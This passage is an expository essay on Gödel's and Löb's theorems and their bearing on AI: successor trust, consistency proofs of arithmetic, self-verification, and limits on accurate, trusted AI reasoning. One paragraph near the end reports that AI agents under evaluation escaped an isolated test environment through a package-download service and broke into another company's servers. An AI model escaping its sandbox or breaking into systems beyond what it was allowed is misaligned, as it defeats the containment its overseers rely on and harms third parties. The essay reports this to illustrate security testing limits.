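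Weaver's solution adds a predicate to arithmetic, "is assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. His axioms let one infer "A is assertible" from any sentence A, and infer that "every number has property F" is assertible if each instance is. They do not include "if A is assertible, then A" or assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver shows that the system is consistent if the arithmetic it starts from is sound.

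A machine allowed to act on assertible sentences could act on its assistant's reports and on many conclusions that the other rules exclude. But the system cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible". The designer must decide that assertibility is a good enough reason to act, and the system does not prove this decision correct.

An agent could also give up the demand for proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results on such approval for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible outcomes. They consider several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received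 its evidence.

An agent of this kind can judge that its successor's conclusions are very likely true without deriving a reflection principle. But small risks accumulate over many generations, as they do over the claims in a long book. If each handover to a successor has a one in a million chance of introducing a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error is about 0.1% over a thousand handovers and about 63% over a million.

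The obstacle also does not arise if a fixed program checks every change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems that can modify themselves only through a "gate", such as the kernel of a proof assistant. A language model, a person or a search program can propose a change but must supply the evidence the gate requires.

In Amin's main example, the system is a program that runs other programs, and any change to it must come with a Lean proof that the change extends the existing behaviour without altering it. One change makes the expression (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, stand for 2 × 3 × 4. The gate accepts this change because ordinary sums such as 1 + 2 still give the same answers. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The gate's own standards can also change, but only through another gate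 one level up.

Amin does not discuss Löb's theorem, but the gate is connected to it because the gate checks the derivation itself, line by line, and so does not have to infer anything from the mere fact that a derivation exists. Weaver's machine had to make that inference about its assistant's proof. Checking line by line works well when derivations are short enough to check and the required property is clear. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem needed a stronger guarantee, a proof before building its successor that all the successor's future conclusions would be correct. With a gate, people rely on the kernel instead, for reasons that come from outside the system.

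### Two misreadings

Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(T) from T's own axioms, but it does not make T's consistency unknowable. Other theories, including ones stronger than T, may prove Con(T), and people can have reasons for believing it that are not derivations in T. For example, the small system of arithmetic without variables has a consistency proof that it cannot express. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel said that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent. He took this to be an insight that goes beyond the axioms.

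A theory's failure to prove its own consistency is no reason to doubt it. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including Con(T), so any theory that fails to prove Con(T) is consistent. Among theories that meet the other conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the consistent ones are exactly those that cannot prove their own consistency. We usually can't use this as a test, because failing to find a proof of Con(T) does not establish that none exists.

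The theorem also does not show that actual systems are unreliable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems that limit what AI systems can do and what people can prove about them. It correctly describes Löb's theorem as showing that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. But it lists the theorem under "unverifiability" and concludes that impossibility results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

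Löb's theorem does not support such a broad conclusion, because a system can still prove that a particular program has a particular property. PA, for example, proves that the counter never becomes negative without proving anything about its own soundness. An agent can likewise prove that its successor will never send a message outside a certain network, if the successor's design makes that impossible whatever the successor concludes. The agent needs a reflection principle only when the safety of an action depends on the successor's reasoning being correct.

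The theorem also does not apply directly to a language model, because the statements a model produces don't generally meet P1, P2 and P3. It does apply to PA, but PA can still be perfectly reliable. If PA is sound, every theorem it proves is true, even though it cannot prove Con(PA). A proof in PA that a program is safe depends on PA's axioms being acceptable, but every proof in arithmetic already depended on its axioms in this way before the theorem was published in 1931.

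## What self-checking remains possible

If PA is consistent, Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in PA. People can still prove Con(PA) in another theory, prove a weaker claim in PA, or settle for a high probability that PA is consistent. All of these depend on assumptions that someone could doubt.

Chow (2018) recounts in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that a few eminent mathematicians have doubted PA's consistency. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, said he seriously suspected that someone might find an inconsistency in PA. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one in a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error in his proof. Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA an open problem.

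### A proof in set theory

Most mathematicians would say the problem was solved long ago, because ZFC proves Con(PA). The proof constructs the set of natural numbers, shows that PA's axioms are true of it, and uses the fact that the rules of logic preserve truth. It has the same form as the soundness proof for the small system without variables. PA cannot carry out this proof because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, whereas set theory can define it because it treats the natural numbers as a single object. Axioms much weaker than ZFC's are enough for the proof.

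Chow points out that mathematicians accept this kind of proof everywhere else. To show that the axioms for an algebraically closed field are consistent, for example, they exhibit the complex numbers. But someone who doubts PA is unlikely to trust ZFC, which assumes infinite sets and can prove everything that PA proves. A consistency proof for ZFC would need further assumptions, and so on endlessly. Chow replies that every proof assumes something, so even without Gödel's theorem, nobody could prove a theory consistent without making assumptions.

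The proof in ZFC that PA is consistent relies on the idea that formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", however long, express definite properties of numbers. This is the idea a doubter would question, and anyone who accepts it has good reason to believe that PA is consistent.

Other proofs establish only relative consistency, which means that if one theory is consistent, so is another. The usual method is to show how any contradiction in the second theory could be turned into a contradiction in the first. Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently used this method to prove that PA is consistent if Heyting arithmetic is. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Adding that assumption therefore cannot introduce an inconsistency, though both theories might still be inconsistent for some other reason.

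### Gentzen's countdown

In 1936 Gentzen published a proof of Con(PA) that avoids infinite sets. It needs only primitive recursive arithmetic and a principle about countdowns. Chow explains this principle using nested lists. The empty list, [], is the smallest. Every other list is a finite sequence of lists, none of them greater than the one before it. We compare two lists as we compare words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. If one list runs out before they differ, it is the smaller one. Here are some examples in increasing order.

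| List | Usual name |
|---|---|
| [] | 0 |
|  | 1 |
| [[], []] | 2 |
| ] | ω |
| , []] | ω + 1 |
| , ] | ω · 2 |
| [[[], []]] | ω² |

Logicians call these lists the ordinals below ε₀ (epsilon-zero). Some have infinitely many others below them, but each list is a finite text, and a program can compare any two.

The principle is that every countdown through these lists ends, however long we make it. Suppose we start at ω · 2. The next list must be smaller, so it can be at most ω plus some finite number, perhaps ω + 1,000,000. After at most a million more steps we reach ω or something below it. From ω we have to choose a finite number, and a countdown from a finite number ends.

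Gentzen's method assigns a list to every derivation in PA and gives a procedure that would turn any derivation of ⊥ into another derivation of ⊥ with a smaller list. If PA were inconsistent, we could repeat this procedure forever and get an endless sequence of ever-smaller lists. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

PA can prove the countdown principle for any particular list below ε₀, but not for all of them at once, because it would then prove Con(PA). Gentzen's system can prove Con(PA), but it lacks PA's induction for complicated properties. Neither system contains the other, so Chow rejects the common claim that a consistency proof for PA must use a stronger theory. A sceptic can still object that the natural argument for the countdown principle uses induction on how deeply the lists are nested, applied to a claim about all infinite sequences. But the sceptic now has to doubt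 one principle about finite lists, instead of induction for every property arithmetic can express.

### A theory that cannot prove that products exist

Dan Willard found theories that can prove their own consistency. He calls them "self-justifying" in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results About Self-Justifying Logics* (2011). Gödel's theorem does not rule them out because they contain less arithmetic than Robinson arithmetic (Q). Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the number they start from. The theories can express "x times y is z", but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

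Products matter because they grow quickly. If we start with 2 and double it 300 times, we get a number with 91 digits. If we square it 300 times instead, the result has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. In an economical coding, the code of two texts joined together is about as large as the product of their codes. A theory that cannot prove that products exist therefore cannot easily prove that two derivations can always be joined, which is the step we used to establish condition P2. Willard also uses tableaux, a restricted form of derivation without modus ponens.

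The theory proves its own consistency in one line, because its consistency is an axiom. If we used the diagonal lemma to add such an axiom to PA, the result would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Willard showed that his weaker theories remain consistent with this axiom, and that any true Π1 statement can also be added without making them inconsistent. This does not restore multiplication, because "Every two numbers have a product" is not a Π1 statement.

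Willard's proof gives us good reason to believe that these theories are consistent, but it uses ordinary arithmetic, including multiplication. A theory's one-line proof of its own consistency adds nothing to that reason because, as Chow says of any such system, our doubts would hardly go away "just because it vouched for itself".

### No contradiction shorter than n

PA can also prove limited versions of its consistency. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no derivation of ⊥ in T has n or fewer symbols. If T is consistent and contains Q, it proves this statement for every particular n, because checking every text of up to n symbols is a finite calculation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, though, there are about 10¹³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

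In 1986 Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) explains that, for a large class of natural theories T, he showed that the shortest proof of Con_T(n) in T has a length of at most some polynomial in n. PA and ZF are both in this class. If the polynomial were n³, for example, a billion symbols would be enough for n = 1,000.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes the main idea. A derivation with at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. It can then prove that the axioms in such a derivation are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that ⊥ is false.

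The proofs also have a minimum length. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) states a result by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák about consistent theories that have finitely many axioms and contain a certain weak arithmetic. For each such theory T, there is a number ε above 0 such that a proof of Con_T(n) needs at least n^ε symbols. If ε were ½, a proof for n = 1 trillion would need at least a million symbols.

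Gödel's second theorem for these theories follows from this lower bound. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con_T(n) by substituting n into the general statement. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, or 40 for a trillion, so the proof would be only slightly longer for a trillion than for a thousand. For large enough n, the proof would be shorter than the lower bound.

The short proofs require more trust than the long ones. The long proofs check every text, which takes only calculations that Q can do. Pudlák's method uses the axioms of T to prove that those axioms are true, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts them. An inconsistent T also proves Con_T(n) for every n, including values for which Con_T(n) is false.

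We can limit the axioms instead of the length of derivations. For each finite set of its own axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. Every derivation in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so one of these theorems rules out a contradiction in it. But no proof in PA can combine these infinitely many theorems to establish Con(PA).

### Confidence without proof

Someone who can't prove that PA is consistent might still ask how likely it is. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, develops an alternative for a reasoner that learns which sentences are true as proofs appear.

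The reasoner works like a betting market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which serves as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. The traders are programs that compute their bets reasonably quickly. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition, though it is far too slow to use.

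If the market takes its proofs from PA and PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the market's price on day n for the sentence "PA has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1, even if f(n) is far beyond what anyone could check by day n. Suppose the price were below 0.9 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for a proof of the sentence, and then buy again at the next opportunity. Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, so every purchase would make a profit of at least 0.1. The trader would make unlimited profits without ever having more than one share at risk, which no logical inductor allows. The price must therefore stay at or above 0.9 from some day on, and the same argument works for any other threshold below 1.

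The price of Con(PA) itself approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). Under the market's rules, a trader's holdings are valued in every outcome compatible with the theorems proved so far, and ¬Con(PA) always remains compatible, as the theory U shows. If the price of Con(PA) tended to 1, shares in ¬Con(PA) would become almost free. A trader could then buy an unlimited number of them for a fixed sum, and they would be worth an unlimited amount in an outcome where ¬Con(PA) holds. A similar argument shows that the price cannot tend to 0.

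These results assume that PA is consistent, so they are not independent evidence of its consistency. They also do not establish how soon the prices become reliable. A theory whose shortest contradiction is extremely long could inspire the same confidence until someone found the contradiction.

### Consistency as a series of statements

In *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), a survey of recent work on the question, the logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency in PA.

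Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a derivation of ⊥ in PA". Con(PA) is a single sentence, "for every x, C(x)". Artemov thinks that Hilbert's notion of consistency is instead the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. To prove such a series in PA, he requires two things:

- a selector, which is a program that takes any number n and produces a derivation of C(n) in PA
- a derivation in PA of the statement that the selector always succeeds

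Artemov calls the pair a selector proof. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he points out that mathematicians already use proofs of this kind. Complete induction, for example, lets us assume a property holds of all smaller numbers when we prove it for a given number. Textbooks show how to derive this principle from ordinary induction for any property we choose. PA has no single sentence that covers all the properties, so the textbook method is in effect a selector.

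Artemov's selector for consistency uses the same partial definitions of truth as Pudlák's short proofs. Given a derivation D, it computes the complexity of the formulas in D and chooses a definition of truth that covers them. It then produces a derivation in PA showing that every formula in D is true and ⊥ is not, so ⊥ does not occur in D. PA can prove that this procedure works for every D.

Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. PA already proves each C(n), so adding the whole series as axioms does not strengthen PA, whereas adding Con(PA) does. In the nonstandard structure described earlier for U, every C(n) holds but Con(PA) is false. Artemov considers the falsity of Con(PA) there irrelevant to PA's consistency, because the "derivation of ⊥" in that structure is not an actual derivation. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from Gödel's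 theorem that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

He is right that PA cannot derive Con(PA) from the series. But in the ordinary natural numbers, as he accepts, Con(PA) is true exactly when every C(n) is true. The difference is therefore in what PA can derive, and the same difference arises for other statements about all numbers. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves it for each even number separately, but nobody would count that as a proof of the conjecture. Complete induction differs because PA has no single sentence to prove in that case.

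Artemov requires more than a separate proof of each instance, since PA must also verify the selector. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck acknowledges this in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck, 2019), a post to a logicians' mailing list. Heck's example is the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Its truth ensures that PA proves every instance, but not that PA can prove that every instance is provable.

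### A selector that works for inconsistent theories

Consistency has a much simpler selector, which needs no definition of truth. Given a number x, the selector follows the two cases in Weaver's argument about provable instances.

1. If x does not code a derivation of ⊥, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this.
2. If x does code one, the selector copies out that derivation of ⊥ and adds a few lines that derive C(x) from it by explosion.

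Either way it produces a derivation of C(x), and PA can prove this.

The simple selector also works for inconsistent theories. One example is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 0′, where ⊥ is also 0 = 0′. In Sider's coding, the sentence 0 = 0′ has the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070, so the one-line derivation consisting of the axiom has the number 2¹¹⁹⁰⁷⁰. Given this number, the selector starts with 0 = 0′ and derives "2¹¹⁹⁰⁷⁰ does not code a derivation of 0 = 0′", which is false but follows by the rules of the theory.

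Heck made this objection in 2019, showing that a modest part of PA can prove, for any theory containing Q, that the theory proves every statement in its own consistency series. Heck's example was also PA with 0 = 1 as an axiom. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) uses the simple selector to extend Artemov's result to a wide range of theories, without assuming that they are consistent.

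Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows exactly what such proofs establish. Let F be any check that a program can run on a number. PA has a selector proof that every number passes F exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number passes F". The two cases above show that a proof of this conditional gives a selector proof. If x passes, a calculation proves it, and if x fails, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The converse follows from the earlier argument that a consistent theory is right about such checks. If F is "does not code a derivation of ⊥ in PA", the conditional becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivially true.

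The condition is not trivial when the selector proof is about another theory, W, because PA then has to prove that W is consistent if PA is. This is relative consistency again. Freund and Pakhomov used a selector to prove a result of this kind for PA plus the "slow consistency" statement, which is weaker than Con(PA). But Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof for PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). That theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

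### Artemov's reply

Artemov agrees that the simple selector proves the series but denies that it proves consistency, because if x did code a contradiction, the selector would produce only a "fake proof" that it didn't. In the 2026 survey he calls such selectors "gerrymandered". For him, a consistency proof is first an ordinary mathematical argument that convinces a reader. Translating it into PA then checks that it uses no assumptions beyond PA's axioms. Unlike his own selector, the simple one doesn't come from a convincing argument.

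Critics might object that this brings an informal judgement into what was meant to be a formal proof. Artemov answers that Gödel's theorem also needs such a judgement. A provability formula such as □*, which excludes ⊥ by definition, gives a "consistency" sentence that PA easily proves, but logicians dismiss it because it doesn't express what we mean by consistency. This reply is fair, but it fits poorly with his praise for Grobner's paper, which he describes as extending his framework to other theories. Grobner's general theorem uses the selector that Artemov rejects. Grobner concludes, more cautiously, that a program can produce all the separate proofs even though the theory cannot prove the general statement.

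Artemov's preferred selector has the same problem. In 2024 he extended it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including PA with the added axiom 0 = 0′. Let D again be the one-line derivation of 0 = 0′. Because 0 = 0′ is an axiom, the theory proves it, and so proves that every formula in D is true. It also proves that 0 = 0′ is not true. It therefore proves that 0 = 0′ does not occur in D, even though 0 = 0′ is the only formula in D. As with the simple selector, every step follows the rules.

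Artemov would answer that the informal argument fails here, since no reader will accept 0 = 0′ as true. That is correct, but then the argument convinces only readers who already believe the axioms. He acknowledges in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory. Anyone who believes that all of PA's axioms are true can conclude without a selector that PA is consistent. Someone who doubts PA can consider a different principle in Gentzen's proof, but finds only PA's axioms again in Artemov's. Artemov's proof does show that the argument about each particular derivation needs nothing beyond PA.

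Logicians have disagreed about the importance of this since Artemov's first version appeared in 2019, and Gadsby takes no side. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, wrote that similar results had long been known and that he saw no new philosophical insight. Artemov called Heck's analysis a misunderstanding, because Artemov's own paper had considered the notion Heck discussed and had rejected it in favour of another. Heck answered that the proof Artemov preferred was simply an informal proof of the same thing.

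### Self-verifying AI

Artemov concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI systems and theorem provers. In *Two Models of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), the slides of a talk in Bern, he says that a system can be consistent and "self-aware of that consistency". He also says that with a selector proof, we need to trust only one finite proof, which a person or an independent program can check, instead of infinitely many derivations.

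A program can check each derivation that a formal system produces, whatever the system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out. If self-verification means only this, there was never a barrier to it. Checking the finite selector proof also doesn't show whether the axioms are consistent, since an inconsistent theory has such a proof too.

For the same reason, a selector proof cannot replace the assumption of consistency when people use PA to verify software. Suppose PA proves "every input passes this safety check". If PA is consistent, we can conclude that every input does pass. Artemov argued in 2024 that we no longer need to assume consistency, because PA proves its own. But PA with the added axiom 0 = 0′ also has a selector proof of its own consistency, and this theory proves that every input passes even if some fail.

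The Löbian obstacle remains as well. For any derivation p of a sentence A, PA proves "if p is a derivation of A, then A". An agent that has the derivation can therefore accept its conclusion, which is how Amin's gate works. PA also has a selector proof of the whole series of such statements, so an agent can prove that each one is provable. To approve a successor in advance, the agent needs a proof that whatever the successor derives will be true, and the selector proof does not provide one. The agent's designer could decide that a selector proof is enough reason to act, as Weaver does with assertibility. The designer would then need some other reason to trust the axioms, because an AI system that reasoned from 0 = 0′ could also produce a selector proof of its own consistency, and a proof checker using the same axioms would accept it.

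## What an accurate and trusted AI system cannot decide

A proof checker judges derivations, but people mostly ask AI systems questions, such as whether a program is safe to run, and often get answers without proofs. A system can avoid mistakes by saying "I don't know" whenever it might be wrong. Several recent theorems, which adapt the methods of Gödel and Turing, show that such a system must leave certain questions unanswered, including some that a person can apparently answer easily.

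### A program that does the opposite

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their system receives instances of a task and, for each one, either answers or outputs "don't know". They define the three properties as follows.

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer. If it uses randomness, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
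- A group of people trusts a system if they all assume that it is accurate. Their reasons may be proofs, tests or a mixture of the two, and the assumption may be false.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person can solve an instance and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Human-level reasoning requires a system to have at least some chance of success on every instance, so a single contrived puzzle that it has no chance of solving can disqualify it.

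The puzzle in the proof is about whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Let A be an AI system that judges this, and assume for now that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The following program, G, can obtain its own code by a construction like the one in the diagonal lemma.

1. Ask A whether G is well-behaved.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
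3. Otherwise, stop.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore outputs something else, and G stops. G is then well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be wrong, and A must output "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G is well-behaved. They have solved an instance that A cannot, so A does not reason at human level.

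Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Instead of running A, their program for this case takes as input a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. If T is a possible record and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", the new program runs P on the input (P, T) and returns something different from what P returns. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, P stops whenever a genuine trace ends with that verdict, so the new program always stops. But A can never give the new program that verdict. If it did, we could give the program its own code and the trace of that run as input, and it would have to return something different from what it returns.

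The same method works for many other properties of what programs do, such as never entering a harmful state, as long as running A doesn't affect the property. It also works for planning, because we can treat each state of a computer as a position and each step of a program as a move. Some sequence of moves then reaches the goal exactly when the program stops.

A version of this limit applies even to finite problems. A program could query A about whether the program will stop within a trillion steps, stop at once if A answers that it won't, and otherwise loop forever. If A gave that answer with enough time left for the program to stop, the answer would be wrong. To answer in time, A has to say "don't know", although a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop within a trillion steps. If A instead waits until a trillion steps have passed, it can safely say that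 the program didn't stop in time, so in this version the limit is on A's speed.

### What the person assumes

Accuracy permits no errors, so a system that makes one mistake in a billion answers is not accurate. The theorem is still relevant to real systems, because the argument about G depends on A's answer about G and not on its other answers. The argument fails only if A is wrong about G. If all of A's mistakes are about other programs, G still stops and A still cannot answer that it does.

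Trust matters more, because without it the argument shows only that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. A may be able to prove this too. The person then assumes that A is accurate and concludes that G is well-behaved. If A did the same and announced the conclusion, G would loop forever, so A would not be accurate. The difficulty is related to Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent system from freely assuming that whatever it proves is true.

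So the person's solution is "provably correct" only in a limited sense, because the proof relies on the unproved premise that A is accurate. The theorem also assumes that premise, so the person's conclusion is true. But someone who trusts an inaccurate system can use the same argument to conclude that G stops when it actually loops.

The proof doesn't require the outside observer to be human. Another AI system, B, could also assume that A is accurate and conclude that G is well-behaved. B would have its own version of G, which A might be able to solve. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that improving A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the improved system has its own version of G.

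People can be in A's position too. Suppose a lamp lights up if Ann says it will stay dark, and otherwise stays dark. If Ann never says anything false, she can't say that the lamp will stay dark, although it will, and everyone else who trusts her can say so. Ann may know that it will stay dark, but saying so would make it false. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from its observers, but it is weak evidence that they differ in their ability to reason. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

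They also acknowledge that their theorem concerns the worst case, and that an accurate system may still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest that programs that ask the AI system about themselves may become plausible as AI becomes more general. Programmers may well ask a coding assistant to check software that calls the same assistant, but they would rarely design such software to do the opposite of what the assistant predicts. An attacker might, and the assistant's answer of "don't know" would then be a useful warning.

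### Allowing some wrong answers

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that are sometimes wrong. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it says "halts" for a program with probability p above 0, the program's own probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same condition applies to "does not halt". A calibrated system could therefore say "halts" up to a quarter of the time for a program that never halts.

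The proof uses a program R that repeatedly queries A about R to estimate how often A outputs "halts". If the estimate is more than half the time, R loops forever, and if it is less, R stops. The estimate is right in at least 99% of runs.

| How often A says "halts" about R | How often R halts |
|---|---|
| 70% | at most 1% |
| exactly 50% | at most 10% |
| 30% | at least 99% |
| never | at least 99% |

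In the 50% case, R usually keeps sampling forever, because neither answer is more common. A can be calibrated only if it never outputs "halts". Anyone who assumes that A is calibrated and always finishes can then prove that R halts at least 99% of the time.

Panigrahy and Sharan's conclusion that A must always say "don't know" about R doesn't quite follow, because their definition also lets A say "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time. A probability of 0.25 is close enough to R's real probability of not halting, which is at most 0.01. But A can never give the right answer, "halts", and this is the more important part of the result.

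This condition is also stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A system can be calibrated on average in this way and still be badly wrong about R, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Lucas, Penrose and Turing

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem resembles an argument that human minds surpass all machines, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose developed in 1989. Suppose a machine proves exactly the theorems of a consistent formal system S. The machine cannot prove Con(S), by Gödel's second theorem, but Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that such statements are true. They conclude that no machine can match the mathematician.

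The usual reply is that the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. There are good reasons to believe that PA is consistent. But a machine that matched the mathematician would need a system S that included everything she is willing to accept as proved. To know that this S is consistent, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and people cannot establish this about themselves any more than S can. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem by explicitly assuming trust, but their conclusion is weaker because it applies only to systems that people trust and that deserve that trust.

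In a 1947 lecture, Turing drew a different lesson from the theorems, which was that a machine cannot be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible. He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is a precise version of his first claim, for one definition of "intelligent" and one of "infallible". His second claim still holds, since a system that is allowed to make mistakes can answer many questions on which an accurate system has to abstain.

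### Gödel's argument and human error

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. According to the paraphrase of his 1951 Gibbs Lecture in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019), he thought that either no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular true statement of arithmetic that the human mind cannot master, or both.

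Charlesworth objects that Gödel's argument treats people as infallible reasoners who use only formal rules. Because of explosion, a single contradiction in such a reasoner's system would make the argument fail completely. Unlike many mathematical results, the argument does not stay roughly right when its assumptions are only roughly true. People do not meet those assumptions. Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research, and psychological experiments suggest that people reason largely by imagining situations.

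Charlesworth tries to find a limit that applies to fallible reasoners. He asks whether people could fully understand human thinking. Following the computer scientist Donald Knuth, he takes full understanding to mean being able to write and comprehend a program that accurately simulates that thinking. He concludes that human thinking is not computable, or that people have a "blind spot" that stops them from fully comprehending such a program, or both. He applies the same conclusion to groups of people and to any other real-world entity, which would include AI systems.

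A result that still applies when people make mistakes is more relevant to them than one that doesn't. But Charlesworth's conclusion doesn't establish which alternative is true, and the blind spot concerns a complete simulation of oneself, which people and AI systems don't need in order to find many of their own errors.

### A better search does not make "no" reliable

AI systems often propose many candidates and check each one. As explained earlier, Kang and Kim showed that when a program searches for derivations in this way, proposing better candidates cannot make its conclusion that no derivation exists reliable. Their result also applies to any other search in which the check always finishes, unless some program can decide which problems have a solution. In computer security, for example, the problem is a program and the candidates are inputs that might make it misbehave.

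Better guesses do help. A search that tries 1,000 candidates fails if the right one is number 50,000 on the list, but succeeds if a language model moves it to number 200. For other problems, though, the right candidate will still come after number 1,000.

A search that finds nothing justifies a "no" only if we can calculate how far the search has to go. For example, someone looking for a factor of 10,007 can stop at 100, because every composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root. We cannot calculate such a limit for proofs in a consistent theory that contains Q, or for exploits across all programs.

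If the program returns "don't know" instead of "no", it becomes accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, because each "yes" comes with a solution that has passed the check. The change loses no information, since the failed search did not prove that no solution exists.

Treating a failed search as a "no" usually does little harm in mathematics, but in security people rely on that answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but Kang and Kim point out that routes the tests did not cover remained open. The agents got out through a service for downloading software packages.

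### The consistent reasoning paradox

So far, an accurate system has been unable to answer because no program can decide the question in every case. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler difficulty. An AI can solve some collections of problems without error if each problem always comes in the same wording, but it will make infinitely many mistakes if it must also answer every equivalent wording.

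In one example, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 unit of medicine. Two treatments deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the AI has to decide how long each should last to minimize the total time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, Jen should have only the faster treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any way of dividing the time between them is correct.

The difficulty arises because the question describes the rates with programs. Turing called a number computable if a program can approximate it as closely as we like. The same number has many such programs. One program for the number 1 returns 1, and another returns 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Two questions are equivalent if they use different programs for the same rates. An AI reasons consistently if, whenever it is right about one question, it is right about all equivalent ones. But no program can always tell whether two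 computable numbers are equal, because they may agree to a million decimal places and then differ.

An AI that always answers must go wrong, and we can show why by building a question out of its own code. Both rates start at ½. When someone asks for a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program that computes it first runs the AI on this same question for n steps.

- If the AI has not answered within n steps, the program returns ½.
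- If the AI answered after m steps and gave treatment 1 at least as much time as treatment 2, then a₂ is ½ + 2⁻ᵐ and a₁ is still ½.
- If the AI answered after m steps and gave treatment 2 more time, then a₁ is ½ + 2⁻ᵐ and a₂ is still ½.

The change is small enough that all the earlier approximations were accurate, but it makes the AI's answer wrong, because Jen should have only the treatment the AI did not favour. Like G, these programs wait for the AI's answer and then do the opposite.

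An AI that needs to handle only one wording of each problem can avoid this trap. It memorises the one text that describes equal rates, along with a correct answer. For any other text, it compares the rates to more and more decimal places until they differ, then chooses the faster treatment. This AI is never wrong, but it runs forever if it receives a different description of equal rates.

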